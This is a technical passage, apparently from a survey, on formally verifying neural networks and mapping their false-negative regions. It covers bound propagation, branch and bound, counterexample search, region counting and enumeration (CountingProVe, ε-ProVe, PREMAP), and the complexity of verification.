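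A solver usually begins by letting a take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the query into a linear program but makes the answer less precise. According to the survey *When Deep Learning Meets Polyhedral Theory* (2023), this relaxation is often loose. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) gives the example of ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1.5) on the unit square. At the corner (1, 0) the function equals 0, but the relaxed constraints allow any value up to 0.25 because they depend only on the sum of the inputs, not on where in the square the point lies.

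### Bound propagation

The limits l and u usually come from bound propagation, which computes guaranteed limits layer by layer. It can also resolve some queries by itself.

The simplest version, interval arithmetic, gives every number in the network a lower and an upper limit. In the box with x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.3, every input is truly positive. The first ReLU lies between 0.1 and 0.4, and the second between 0.1 and 0.3. The score is the first minus twice the second, so it lies between 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 and 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2. The threshold of 0.1 falls inside this range, so the result is inconclusive.

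Linear bound propagation carries formulas in x1 and x2 instead of bare numbers, so it keeps track of the x1 that both ReLUs share. Both ReLUs are on throughout the box, so the score is x2 − x1 + 0.5. It ranges from 0.2 − 1 + 0.5 = −0.3 to 0.3 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.0. Every score in the box is below 0.1, so every point in the box is a false negative.

An undecided ReLU has no single formula, so the verifier encloses it between straight lines. If t lies between l and u, the output y satisfies

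y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u(t − l)/(u − l).

These inequalities define a triangle that contains the graph of the ReLU. Ehlers used this triangle in his linear programs, and Tjeng and colleagues point out that the mixed-integer encoding produces the same triangle when the variable a can take any value between 0 and 1.

Solving a linear program with these triangles is still slow for large networks. *Beta-CROWN* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes a faster method called CROWN, which keeps the upper line but replaces the two lower lines with a single one, y ≥ αt, where α is any number from 0 to 1. To find a lower limit on the score, CROWN works backwards from the score to the inputs, using the lower line for each ReLU that raises the score and the upper line for each ReLU that reduces it. This gives one linear formula in the inputs, whose minimum over a box takes almost no computation to find.

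The box with x1 between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.45 and 0.6 shows the gain. It is again entirely truly positive, but the second ReLU is undecided, because its input runs from −0.1 to 0.1. Interval arithmetic gives a lowest score of 0.15 − 2 × 0.1 = −0.05, which is inconclusive. The upper line for the second ReLU is y ≤ 0.5(x1 − 0.6). Substituting it gives

f(x) ≥ x1 + x2 − 0.9 − (x1 − 0.6) = x2 − 0.3 ≥ 0.15.

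The score is above the threshold everywhere, so the box contains no miss.

In the same box, the upper limit on the score is 0.5 with α = 0 or α = 1, but 0.4, the true maximum, with α = 0.5. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid limit, so a program can repeatedly adjust the slopes to lower the limit without risking a wrong answer. Wang and colleagues refer to CROWN with adjusted slopes as α-CROWN.

### A single miss or a whole box of misses

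A user can ask whether a box contains a miss, or whether the network misses the whole box. Different evidence settles the two questions:

| Question about a truly positive box | Evidence for "yes" | Evidence for "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Does it contain a miss? | one input with a score below θ | a lower limit on the score of θ or more |
| Does the network miss all of it? | an upper limit on the score below θ | one input with a score of θ or more |

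The box with x1 between 0.8 and 1 and x2 between 0.2 and 0.3 has its centre at (0.9, 0.25), where the network's score is −0.15. This one score proves, without any bounds, that the box contains a miss. The linear formula's upper limit of 0.0 is low enough to prove that the whole box is missed, but the interval limit of 0.2 is too high.

A standard verifier can answer both questions. For the question about the whole box, the user reverses the output condition so that the verifier searches for an input with a score of at least θ. If the verifier returns UNSAT, the network labels every input in the box negative. Describing an arbitrarily shaped false-negative region takes many such boxes or other simple sets.

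### Branch and bound

When bounds are inconclusive, the verifier can divide the set and try again on the parts, where the limits are usually tighter. This method, branch and bound, repeats three steps:

1. Compute a lower limit on the score for a part. If the limit is at least θ, the part contains no miss and the verifier discards it.
2. Otherwise, run the network on one or more inputs from the part. If one scores below θ, stop and return SAT.
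3. Otherwise, split the part in two and return to the first step with each half.

If no parts are left, the answer is UNSAT. The verifier can split an input range or an undecided ReLU. Applied to the box with x1 between 0.6 and 0.8 and x2 between 0.45 and 0.6, with interval arithmetic as the only source of bounds, the method produces these parts:

| Range of x1 | Lowest score by intervals | Next step |
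|---|---|---|
| 0.6 to 0.8 | −0.05 | split the second ReLU, at x1 = 0.7 |
| 0.6 to 0.7 | 0.15 | discard |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.05 | split the input range at x1 = 0.75 |
| 0.7 to 0.75 | 0.15 | discard |
| 0.75 to 0.8 | 0.10 | discard |

The proof takes five interval calculations, whereas the linear formula settled the same box in one. Bounds that are quick to compute therefore require extra splits, and verifier designers have to balance the speed of each calculation against the number of splits. At worst, the verifier splits every undecided ReLU, which amounts to plain case splitting and is slow but always reaches an answer.

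In deeper networks, splitting a ReLU in a hidden layer adds a constraint on a value inside the network, which ordinary bound propagation cannot use. Wang and colleagues give the example of two numbers x and y between −1 and 1. Bound propagation puts x + y between −2 and 2, but it cannot use a split elsewhere that requires x − y ≥ 0. The limits therefore stay loose, and the verifier may keep dividing parts that contain no inputs.

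β-CROWN builds the constraint into the formula for the score. If some quantity g is never negative in a part, then f(x) ≥ f(x) − βg for any β ≥ 0, and a well-chosen β gives a better lower limit on f. The same arithmetic works for the slanted edge of the truly positive set in the example network, where the condition is x1 + x2 ≥ 1. When x1 ≤ 0.7, the score on that set is x1 + x2 − 0.9. Minimising this formula over the rectangle without the condition gives −0.9. Subtracting β(x1 + x2 − 1) with β = 1 instead leaves exactly 0.1, which equals the threshold, so there are no misses with x1 ≤ 0.7.

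The verifier α,β-CROWN, which Afzal and colleagues used on images, adjusts the slopes α and the multipliers β together by gradient steps. It processes many parts at once on graphics processors. On a common set of queries about small photographs, Wang and colleagues report that β-CROWN with branch and bound was up to 1,000 times faster than branch and bound with linear programs. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes the combination of splitting and bound propagation as the basis of most modern verifiers.

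The order of the splits still matters. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) explains that splitting a well-chosen ReLU brings the solver much closer to an answer than splitting a poorly chosen one. Wang and colleagues tried two rules for choosing. The first estimates how much each split would improve the bound and picks the one with the largest estimated improvement. The second computes actual bounds for a few of the most promising splits before picking one.

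### Searching for misses without a proof

A verifier needs only one false negative to return SAT, so it often helps to search for one before computing any bounds. Gradient search does this by starting from an input and repeatedly taking a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, moving back into the set whenever a step leaves it.

In the example network, a search that starts at a truly positive input with x1 > 0.7 moves right and down until it reaches (1, 0), the worst false negative. A search that starts with x1 < 0.7 moves to the diagonal and stops there at a score of exactly 0.1, because no small step within the set lowers the score. About half of random starts in the truly positive set fail this way. In the version with c = 0.99, about 98% fail. The 2% success rate still compares well with random testing, since only 0.02% of truly positive inputs are false negatives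 in that version.

*Optimization + Abstraction* (Anderson, Pailoor and colleagues, 2019) combines search with proof in a verifier named Charon. Charon runs a gradient search first, computes bounds if the search finds no false negative, and splits the box if the bounds are inconclusive. Splitting helps both the search and the proof, since a smaller box has tighter bounds and fewer places for a search to get stuck.

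They compared Charon with two other complete verifiers on 585 problems about images of digits and objects, with a limit of 1,000 seconds each. The question was whether brightening some pixels could change the network's label. Charon found counterexamples in 123 problems, Reluplex in one, and ReluVal, which uses bounds and splitting without a search, in none. Reluplex solved few problems of any kind, so its result may mostly reflect its speed. ReluVal is the more informative comparison, because it managed between 35% and 70% of the proofs that Charon found but not one counterexample. (To guarantee that Charon always stops, Anderson and colleagues let it accept inputs that only come within a small margin δ of a violation. A user looking for false negatives should therefore run the network on each reported input and compare the score with θ.)

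A search can miss a counterexample, so finding none doesn't prove that none exists. Tjeng and colleagues measured how often this happens with a digit classifier, allowing each pixel to change by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gradient search found a counterexample, an input that the network mislabels, for 39.22% of the test images. Their complete verifier determined whether one existed for every image and found one for 48.98%. The network already misclassified 26.13% of the images without any change. Among the images that it classified correctly but that had a counterexample within the limit, the search therefore missed about 43%. With a limit of 0.1 and a network trained for that limit, the gap was much smaller, at 4.11% for the search and 4.38% for the verifier.

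Other search methods don't use gradients. *Fast Falsification of Neural Networks using Property Directed Testing* (Das and Mohalik, 2021) presents a tool called FFN, which uses the property to determine which output to raise or lower. For the ACAS Xu networks, it runs 150 random inputs at a time, keeps the best, and narrows the input ranges around the good ones. It works with any activation function because it only runs the network.

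FFN was faster than two complete verifiers in most of the cases that Das and Mohalik compared. In one case, it took half a second, while the others took 6 and 50 seconds. For the two properties about an intruder directly ahead, it found counterexamples in three networks, typically with the first random input. These must be the three networks that Katz and colleagues left out of the properties, so "clear of conflict" may be acceptable advice there.

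The comparison covers only cases in which FFN succeeded in more than 90 of 100 runs. It leaves out the property that a network never advises a strong turn when vertical separation is large, on which Reluplex had timed out. FFN found a counterexample to this property, but evidently not reliably. For another property, FFN found no counterexample in any of the 45 networks, and a complete verifier proved there were none. From FFN's output alone, a user could not have known whether a network had no counterexamples or the search had missed them.

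## How is the whole false-negative region found, rather than one point in it?

A verifier that returns SAT stops after finding one false negative, which does not show how far the false-negative region extends. A second counterexample helps little, because it may lie right next to the first. The alternative is to describe the region with simple shapes, such as boxes or polytopes (shapes with flat sides, like a triangle), and analyse a whole shape at a time.

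### Recursive splitting

*The #DNN-Verification Problem* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) describes an algorithm that finds the region by recursive splitting. It takes a box of truly positive inputs and uses an ordinary verifier to check whether the classifier misses none of them or all of them. It discards the box if there are no misses and records it if every input is missed. Otherwise, it cuts the box in half and repeats the checks on each half. The recorded boxes do not overlap, so their sizes add up to the size of the region.

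A box that straddles the edge of the truly positive set P needs a further query. An input in such a box is not a false negative if it is truly negative or scores at least θ, so the verifier has to check both conditions.

The triangle of false negatives in the example network has two slanted edges. However small the boxes are, some straddle an edge, so the splitting never finishes unless the user sets a smallest box size. The table shows the result of covering the input space with equal squares. It ignores squares that the triangle touches only at a corner.

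| Side of each square | Squares inside the triangle | Squares crossed by an edge | Limits on the triangle's area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6 | 6 | 0.06 to 0.12 |
| 0.05 | 30 | 12 | 0.075 to 0.105 |
| 0.01 | 870 | 60 | 0.087 to 0.093 |

The squares inside the triangle give the lower limit on the area, and adding the crossed squares gives the upper limit. The true area is 0.09. Recursive splitting would cover the interior with a few large boxes, so it would do most of its work along the edges.

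The work of covering a region's edge with smaller boxes grows quickly with the number of inputs. With two inputs, the edge is a line, and covering it with squares a tenth as wide takes ten times as many squares. With three inputs, the edge is a surface, and boxes a tenth as wide take a hundred times as many. With d inputs, the factor is 10^(d−1), which is 10,000 for the five inputs of the ACAS Xu networks.

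Choosing the boxes more cleverly helps, but covering slanted edges still takes many boxes. The largest box inside the triangle has x1 between 0.85 and 1 and x2 between 0.15 and 0.45. Its area is 0.15 × 0.3 = 0.045, half that of the triangle. Three smaller triangles remain, and the largest box in each again fills half of it, so four boxes cover 75%. Repeating the step on the seven remaining triangles covers 87.5% with 11 boxes. Each round halves the uncovered area and roughly doubles the number of boxes, so passing 99% takes 247 boxes, while a single polytope with three sides covers the triangle exactly.

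Splitting the input space into boxes works best when a network has few inputs and gives the same answer over large areas. Controllers that take physical measurements often meet both conditions. In *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers*, Sydney Katz and colleagues (2021) mapped the advice of VerticalCAS networks with four inputs and five hidden layers of 25 ReLUs. For each box, a verifier determines which of the nine advisories the network could give in it. If there is more than one, the program splits the box, unless the box is already at the minimum size. If the only possible advisory is "clear of conflict" and the correct response throughout the box is an alert, every point in the box is a false negative.

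Calls to the verifier take most of the time, so the program first runs the network at the corners of the box. If two corners receive different advice, the box is mixed, and the program can split it without calling the verifier. The program also uses the corners to choose where to split, leaving an input whole if the advice at the corners never changes along that input.

| Way of splitting | Intruder's vertical speed fixed | All inputs free |
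|---|---|---|
| Equal boxes of the minimum size | 235.5 s | about 16,000 s (estimate) |
| Halving every input of a mixed box | 21.9 s | 2,500 s |
| Splitting according to the corners | 5.5 s | 656 s |

With all inputs free, the corner method is about 24 times as fast as using equal boxes. The advantage disappears for networks with many inputs because the number of corners per box doubles with each added input, from 16 for four inputs to over a million for 20. Katz and colleagues note that in the worst case, the splitting ends with the same small boxes everywhere, and the computation grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

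### Why exact counting is hard

Deciding whether a network has a single violating input is already NP-complete. Marzari and colleagues prove that counting such inputs is #P-complete, which makes it as hard as any problem in #P, the class of problems that involve counting solutions that are easy to check.

Their proof turns a logical formula into a network. The formula consists of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the task is to count the ways of making a, b and c true or false that satisfy every clause. The network takes a 1 for true and a 0 for false. It computes "not c" as 1 − c, and the example clause as

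1 − ReLU(1 − (a + b + 1 − c)) = 1 − ReLU(c − a − b).

This is 0 when a = 0, b = 0 and c = 1, the one combination that breaks the clause, and 1 in the other seven cases. The output layer adds up the clause values, so for a formula with n clauses the output is n exactly when the formula is true. The inputs with output n correspond one-to-one with the formula's solutions. An algorithm that quickly counted these inputs would therefore quickly count the solutions, which nobody knows how to do.

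The correspondence depends on restricting the inputs to 0 and 1. If the network also accepted fractions, a = b = 0.5 and c = 1 would satisfy the example clause without matching any solution of the formula. For the general case, the proof assumes a finite grid of inputs, as on a computer that stores numbers to a fixed number of digits.

Listing the boxes of a region is at least as hard as counting, because adding up the sizes of the boxes in a complete list gives the count. Unless P = NP, no fast deterministic algorithm can guarantee an estimate of the count even to within a constant factor. Practical methods therefore use random numbers or may leave part of the region undescribed.

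### Estimating the count

CountingProVe, the randomised method in the same paper, counts the violations in a small part of the input space and scales up the result:

1. Sample violating inputs in the current box and cut the box at their median along one input, so that about half of them fall on each side.
2. Choose one side at random and discard the other.
3. Once the box is small enough for an exact count, stop and double the count once for every cut.

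In the example network, a cut at x1 = 0.912 divides the triangle into two parts, each with area 0.045. Doubling the area of either part gives the correct total of 0.09. An uneven cut at x1 = 0.85 leaves 0.0225 on the left and 0.0675 on the right, so the estimate is either 0.045 or 0.135. The two estimates still average 0.09, because each violating input has a one-half probability of being kept at each cut, wherever the cut falls.

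An estimate that is right on average can still be too high in a particular run. CountingProVe therefore multiplies it by 2^−β, for a small positive β, and Markov's inequality limits the chance of exceeding the true rate to 2^−β. The program repeats the procedure t times and keeps the lowest estimate, which is too high only if all t estimates are, so the chance falls to 2^−βt. With β = 0.02 and t = 350, this is 2^−7, or about 0.8%. Applying the same procedure to the inputs that meet the requirement gives an upper limit on the violations. Each limit holds with 99.2% confidence, and both hold together with at least 98.4%, slightly less than the 99% that Marzari and colleagues state for the interval.

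For three networks with two inputs and two hidden layers of 32 ReLUs, the exact algorithm took 196 to 234 minutes. CountingProVe took 34 to 45 minutes and gave intervals about three percentage points wide. With five inputs, the exact algorithm had not finished after 24 hours, while CountingProVe took about two hours.

CountingProVe was also tested on ACAS Xu networks, using a property about an intruder that is distant and much slower. ACAS Xu issues the advisory with the lowest score, and the property is violated when "clear of conflict" gets the highest. A violation is therefore closer to a false alarm than to a missed alert. For one network, CountingProVe estimated after four hours that between 2.35% and 5.22% of the inputs in the property's domain violate it.

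Plain sampling does much better on this task. *Enumerating Safe Regions in Deep Neural Networks with Provable Probabilistic Guarantees* (Marzari, Corsi and colleagues, 2023) reports that testing a million random inputs for the same network and property took half a second and gave a violation rate of 2.65%. The 95% margin of error for a sample of that size is about 0.03 percentage points. Counting with a verifier therefore has little to offer a developer who only wants the rate under a distribution that is easy to sample.

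CountingProVe also does not replace a verifier when there are no violations. Another ACAS Xu property forbids advising "clear of conflict" when an intruder is straight ahead and approaching. On five networks that satisfy this property, CountingProVe took more than three and a half hours per network and gave upper limits on the violation rate between 2.26% and 2.88%. An UNSAT answer from a complete verifier proves that the rate is exactly zero.

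### Boxes with a statistical guarantee

The paper with the sampling comparison is mainly about locating the region. Its method, ε-ProVe, keeps the recursive splitting but replaces the verifier with random samples. It draws n inputs from a box and looks at the lowest and highest scores. It records the box as safe if all the samples meet the requirement and as unsafe if all of them violate it. Otherwise it splits the box, down to a minimum side length ε.

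The calculation behind the limit for a clean test applies here to one box at a time. If more than a fraction 1 − R of a box violated the requirement, all n samples would avoid the violations with a probability below R^n. When ε-ProVe records a box as safe, the confidence that at most 1 − R of it is unsafe is therefore

α = 1 − R^n.

The confidence that all m boxes are right is (1 − R^n)^m, where n is the number of samples per box. With R = 99.5% and 10,000 boxes, a total confidence of 99.9% takes about 3,220 samples per box. Marzari and colleagues used 3,500.

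The guarantee allows up to 0.5% of each recorded box to be wrong. To see how much is wrong in practice, they ran an exact counter on all 252 safe boxes that ε-ProVe returned for one network with two inputs. In 250 boxes there were no violations, and in the other two the violation rates were 0.031% and 0.049%. (The paper gives the permitted limit as 0.05%, apparently a misprint for 0.5%.)

Whether an error of this size matters depends on which boxes the user wants. A developer who collects unsafe boxes for retraining loses little if 0.5% of a box is classified correctly. But for someone who wants to rule out false negatives, that 0.5% can contain all of them. In the version of the example network with c = 0.99, only 0.02% of the truly positive inputs are false negatives, so a sample of 3,500 truly positive inputs has about a 50% chance of containing none. If it contains none, ε-ProVe would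 record the entire truly positive set as safe at the first step. The guarantee would still be correct, since 0.02% is less than 0.5%.

In exchange, the method is fast:

| Network | Inputs | Safe boxes | Share covered by the boxes | Actual safe share | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small test network | 2 | 335 | 78.5% | 79.1% (exact count) | 0.4 s |
| ACAS Xu | 5 | 2,462 | 97.5% | 99.3% (sampling) | 27 s |
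| Robot navigation | 22 | 545 | 64.7% | 67.6% (sampling) | 61 s |

The exact count for the small network took 234 minutes.

Marzari and colleagues also prove a lower bound on how much of the safe region the boxes cover. If the region consists of boxes whose sides are at least k times ε, then ε-ProVe finds at least ((k − 2)/k)^d of it, where d is the number of inputs. Part of the region can be missed because the recorded boxes lie on a grid, which can cut off almost one grid step at each end of each side. For k = 10, the guaranteed share is 64% with two inputs, 33% with five and less than 1% with 22. The guarantee is therefore very weak for the navigation network, although in practice the boxes covered about 96% of the safe share.

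The splitting method affects the number of boxes more than the coverage. For the ACAS Xu network in the table, making each cut where it best separates safe from unsafe samples produced 2,462 boxes. Randomly choosing which input to cut produced between 22,853 and 31,515 boxes and took more than four minutes.

### Polytopes from linear bounds

Boxes fit slanted edges badly. Linear bound propagation offers better shapes, because it encloses the score between two linear formulas, and each formula defines a flat edge. Suppose that for all inputs in a set C,

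L(x) ≤ f(x) ≤ U(x),

where L and U are linear. If U(x) < θ at some input, then f(x) < θ as well, so the network labels it negative. If f(x) < θ, then L(x) < θ too. For the truly positive inputs in C this gives

{x in P ∩ C : U(x) < θ} ⊆ {x in P ∩ C : f(x) < θ} ⊆ {x in P ∩ C : L(x) < θ}.

The preimage of a set of outputs is the set of all inputs that the network maps into it. The false-negative region is the part of P inside the preimage of the scores below θ. The set on the left lies inside this region and the set on the right contains it, so they are an under-approximation and an over-approximation of the region. Both sets are polytopes if P and C are.

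In the example network, the first ReLU is on for all truly positive inputs, so f(x) = x1 + x2 − 0.9 − 2y, where y is the output of the second ReLU. For any slope α between 0 and 1, y ≥ α(x1 − 0.7), and therefore

f(x) ≤ x1 + x2 − 0.9 − 2α(x1 − 0.7).

The slope decides how much of the triangle the inner polytope covers:

| Slope α | Condition for a certain miss | Area |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | x1 + x2 < 1, impossible in P | 0 |
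| 0.5 | x2 < 0.3 | 0.045 |
| 1 | x2 < x1 − 0.4 | 0.09 |

With α = 1 the inner polytope is the whole triangle, and the program has not split anything.

The outer polytope uses the upper line for the second ReLU. For x1 from 0 to 1, this line is y ≤ 0.3·x1, so f(x) ≥ 0.4·x1 + x2 − 0.9. The truly positive inputs for which this lower bound is below 0.1 form a triangle of area 0.30, more than three times the true area. Restricting x1 to the range 0.6 to 1 tightens the line to y ≤ 0.75(x1 − 0.6) and reduces the area to 0.12. Splitting at x1 = 0.7, where the second ReLU changes state, removes the remaining error, because there are no false negatives below 0.7 and the score is exactly linear above it.

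An outer approximation can also shrink a query before any further splitting. A miss in the example network requires 2·ReLU(x1 − 0.7) > x1 + x2 − 1. The right-hand side is never negative in P, so x1 must be above 0.7. The inequality then simplifies to x2 < x1 − 0.4, and since x1 is at most 1, x2 must be below 0.6. The search can therefore be limited to the box with x1 from 0.7 to 1 and x2 from 0 to 0.6, which excludes 82% of the square. The triangle of misses fills half of that box.

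### PREMAP and INVPROP

Zhang, Wang and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Provable Preimage Under-Approximation for Neural Networks*, combined linear bounds with splitting in a method that covers a preimage with polytopes that do not overlap. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *PREMAP*, extended it to outer approximations and made it faster. The program keeps a list of subregions, each with its own polytope, and repeats the following steps:

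1. Estimate, from random samples, how much of the preimage each polytope fails to cover (or, for an outer approximation, how much it includes by mistake), and pick the subregion with the largest gap.
2. Split this subregion across one input or at one ReLU.
3. Compute new linear bounds for both parts and adjust the slopes to improve the volume of the polytopes.

An ordinary verifier adjusts the slopes to improve the bound at the worst input. PREMAP needs a good fit over the whole subregion, so it maximises the number of sampled points inside an inner polytope, or minimises the number inside an outer one. This number changes in jumps, so gradient methods can't optimise it directly. PREMAP therefore replaces the inside-or-outside test with a smooth function of the distance to the constraints.

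The samples only guide the search. Because the linear bounds are sound, every input in an inner polytope belongs to the preimage, no matter when the user stops the program. The 2023 paper also claims that a split never reduces the total volume covered. The later version says only that splits typically improve the approximation.

For low-dimensional problems, PREMAP splits the inputs. Images have too many inputs for this, since halving the range of each of the 784 pixels in an MNIST digit once would give 2^784 parts. For images, PREMAP instead splits the ReLU that divides the sampled points most evenly. Splitting a ReLU also removes the error in the linear bounds for that neuron. The 2024 version uses the multipliers from β-CROWN to carry the effect of each split through the rest of the network, which improved precision by up to 58.6% on one digit task. Better rules for choosing which input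 to split roughly halved the average computing time needed for the same precision.

INVPROP, a method by Kotha and colleagues, also computes outer approximations by tightening bounds backwards from a set of outputs. It can give an inner approximation by enclosing everything outside the preimage and taking what remains. Zhang and colleagues compared the two methods on a small network that assigns points in a square to four parking lots, using an exact method as the reference. The figures below are for the first lot. Coverage is the volume of the approximation divided by that of the preimage, so inner approximations have values below 1 and outer ones above 1.

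| Method | Inner coverage | Time | Outer coverage | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 1 | 3,111 s | 1 | 3,111 s |
| INVPROP | 0.921 | 2.6 s | 1.043 | 0.9 s |
| PREMAP | 0.957 | 1.1 s | 1.092 | 1.1 s |

The other three lots show the same pattern. PREMAP is better for inner approximations and INVPROP for outer ones, at least on this task. Since PREMAP stops when it reaches a target coverage, the figures do not show the best fit it could achieve. Zhang and colleagues could not compare the methods on larger problems because the INVPROP implementation they tested handled only two inputs.

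For VerticalCAS networks with a single layer of 21 ReLUs, the exact method took 6,363 seconds and produced 131 polytopes. The 2023 program covered 91% of the preimage with 12 polytopes in 11 seconds. The exact method could not handle the larger networks below because it describes every linear piece of the network separately. For those networks, the 2023 program had a coverage target of 75%.

| Task | Input range | Polytopes | Coverage | Time |
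|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole, balancing a pole | angular velocity −2 to −1 | 8 | 82.0% | 9 s |
| Cartpole, balancing a pole | angular velocity −2 to 0 | 32 | 76.5% | 27 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, a control task | one input within ±0.2 | 61 | 75.4% | 78 s |
| Dubinsrejoin, a control task | one input within ±0.3 | 1,002 | 57.6% | 1,267 s |
| MNIST digit | pixel changes up to 0.07 | 247 | 75.2% | 122 s |
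| MNIST digit | pixel changes up to 0.08 | 522 | 75.1% | 306 s |
| MNIST digit | pixel changes up to 0.09 | 733 | 16.5% | 507 s |

Beyond a certain size of input region, the program no longer reached its target. Widening the range in Dubinsrejoin from ±0.2 to ±0.3 took 16 times as long, and coverage still fell to 57.6%. On the digits, the last widening of 0.01 took only about 1.7 times as long, but coverage fell sharply. The position of the changes also matters. When only the pixels in a small patch could change, but to any value, coverage was 38.2% after 456 seconds for a 4 × 4 patch at the centre of the image and 84.2% after 10 seconds for a 7 × 7 patch in a corner. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the central pixels influence the output more and so leave more ReLUs undecided.

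For the digits, the polytopes contain altered images that the network is guaranteed to label correctly. The rest of the neighbourhood contains all the errors, but also many correctly labelled images that no polytope covers yet. Reversing the output condition would give polytopes that contain only false negatives.

For pixel changes up to 0.04, the verifier α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" after 267 seconds, whereas two polytopes from the 2023 program reached a coverage of 100.0% in 3 seconds. That coverage is estimated from samples, which can miss a small gap. The polytopes prove that the network is right on nearly all of the neighbourhood, but the coverage figure alone does not prove that it is right everywhere.

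### From a region to a miss rate

The volume of the region gives the miss rate only if all inputs are equally likely. If the inputs have a probability density p, the miss rate among truly positive inputs is

(probability of the false-negative region) / (probability of P),

where each probability is the integral of p over the set. With evenly distributed inputs, the example network's miss rate is 0.09/0.5 = 18%. Suppose that in actual use large values of x1 are more common, with density 2·x1, while x2 remains even. The triangle then has probability 0.162 and P has probability 2/3, so the miss rate is 24.3%. If a stuck sensor holds x1 at 1, every input is truly positive, and the network misses those with x2 < 0.6, which is 60% of them. The triangle is the same in all three cases, so a developer who knows it can calculate the new rate without repeating the search.

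Boxes make the calculation easy when the inputs are independent, because the probability of a box is the product of the probabilities of its sides. Under the density 2·x1, the largest box inside the triangle has probability (1² − 0.85²) × 0.3 = 0.083. Dividing this by 2/3 gives a miss rate of at least 12.5%. Adding more inner boxes raises this lower bound, and boxes that enclose the region give an upper bound. Both bounds are proven if the box probabilities are exact and the verifier is sound. Splitting the boxes with the most probability narrows the gap between the bounds fastest.

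Polytopes fit the region more tightly, but their probability is harder to compute. One can estimate it by drawing inputs from the distribution and counting how many fall inside. This requires no oracle, because the polytopes already identify the misses, but the result is again a statistical estimate. Zhang and colleagues face this problem when they use polytopes to verify statements such as "the network gives the right answer on at least 90% of this region". Their 2023 algorithm computes the exact volume before it confirms such a statement, because a sampled volume could be slightly too high. The algorithm in the 2024 version omits this step and accepts the sampled volume.

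In a system that acts repeatedly, the network's decisions influence which inputs it receives next, so no fixed distribution describes them. Katz and colleagues therefore calculated the probability that a VerticalCAS encounter ends in a near mid-air collision. They modeled how both aircraft may accelerate during the next second, including a 20% chance that the pilot moves against the previous advisory. They assumed the most dangerous advisory when a box allows several, and the worst box when an outcome could lead to several. Repeating the calculation for every box until the values converge gives an upper limit on that probability, provided the aircraft model is accurate.

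Because of these worst-case assumptions, the limit is only useful if the boxes are small in the regions that most affect it. With the intruder descending at 90 feet per second and 40 seconds to go, the boxes from the corner method gave an uninformative limit of 100%. Splitting them further wherever the next boxes differed in risk increased their number from 340,000 to 8.9 million and lowered the limit to 3.05%. When all inputs could vary, the calculation took about ten days on nine processor cores and gave a limit of 6.05% for the worst starting state. For level flight, the limit was 4.73%. A missed alert adds little to these figures if the network corrects it a second later, but a lot if it leaves no time to climb or descend.

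## Which activation functions and network types can be analysed?

Most of the networks described so far use ReLUs, which let a verifier break a query into linear programs. Other networks use smooth curves or multiply two computed values together. For each type, a user needs to know whether any algorithm always gives the right answer, how long it can take, and whether a faster method can at least compute sound bounds. Nobody knows, for instance, whether an exact algorithm exists for deep networks of smooth curves, yet sound bounds settle many practical queries about them. (Networks with random weights, such as Bayesian neural networks, raise different problems.)

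### Piecewise-linear functions

A piecewise-linear function consists of straight segments, of which ReLU has two. Sälzer and Lange (2022) proved in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* that verification is NP-complete for networks of such functions. Someone with the right certificate can therefore confirm a SAT answer quickly, but an algorithm that always found the answer quickly would also give fast solutions to many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

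The Reluplex paper had claimed the same for ReLUs, with the counterexample as the certificate. Sälzer and Lange object that this argument doesn't limit the number of digits in the counterexample, so checking it might take a very long time. Their certificate lists which segment each neuron uses, which leaves a single linear program, as in case splitting. This program can be solved in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the program's size. So networks with a small, fixed number of ReLUs are easy to verify, however many inputs they have. This fits the finding by Tjeng and colleagues that the number of undecided ReLUs matters more than the size of the network.

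Sälzer and Lange show that the problem is hard by translating 3SAT into a network. 3SAT is the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause of a formula, where each clause has three variables. Marzari and colleagues used a similar translation in their counting proof but had to exclude fractional inputs. Ordinary queries allow fractional inputs, so Sälzer and Lange's network has to rule them out itself.

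The Reluplex paper tried to exclude fractions with the extra output ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x + ε − 1), which was supposed to lie between 0 and ε only when x is close to 0 or 1. With ε = 0.1, however, it is also 0 at x = 0.5. Sälzer and Lange replace it with

ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½ = |x − ½| − ½,

which is 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1.

One hidden layer is enough for the whole construction. For the single clause "a or b or not c", with inputs between 0 and 1, the network computes

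y = |a − ½| + |b − ½| + |c − ½| − ReLU(c − a − b).

The first three terms add up to 1.5 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the last term subtracts 1 if those inputs break the clause. So y is 1.5 at (1, 0, 1), which satisfies the clause. It is 0.5 at (0, 0, 1), which breaks the clause, and also at (0.5, 0.5, 1), where two inputs are neither 0 nor 1. A formula with n variables needs one subtracted ReLU per clause, and y can reach n/2 if and only if the formula has a solution.

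A small change turns this into a question about false negatives. Let every input between 0 and 1 be truly positive, let the score be −y, and set θ = ½ − n/2. A solution of the formula scores −n/2, which is below θ, so it is a miss. If the formula has no solution, y never exceeds n/2 − 1, so every score is above θ and the network has no misses. The bound on y holds because moving inputs towards ½ to make up for an unsatisfied clause lowers the first terms by at least as much as it gains on that clause. A fast test for false negatives would therefore solve every 3SAT problem quickly.

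Sälzer and Lange also prove that the problem stays hard when all weights and biases come from a set of three numbers, one negative, one zero and one positive. Neither simple weights nor a shallow network makes the problem easy in the worst case. But the proof uses at least one input per variable, so it does not show that the problem is hard for networks with only a few inputs, such as those for VerticalCAS.

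### Is an exact answer computable for smooth functions?

The sigmoid, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t), is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The hyperbolic tangent, or tanh, has the same shape but rises from −1 to 1. Neither has straight segments, so case splitting never reduces the query to linear programs.

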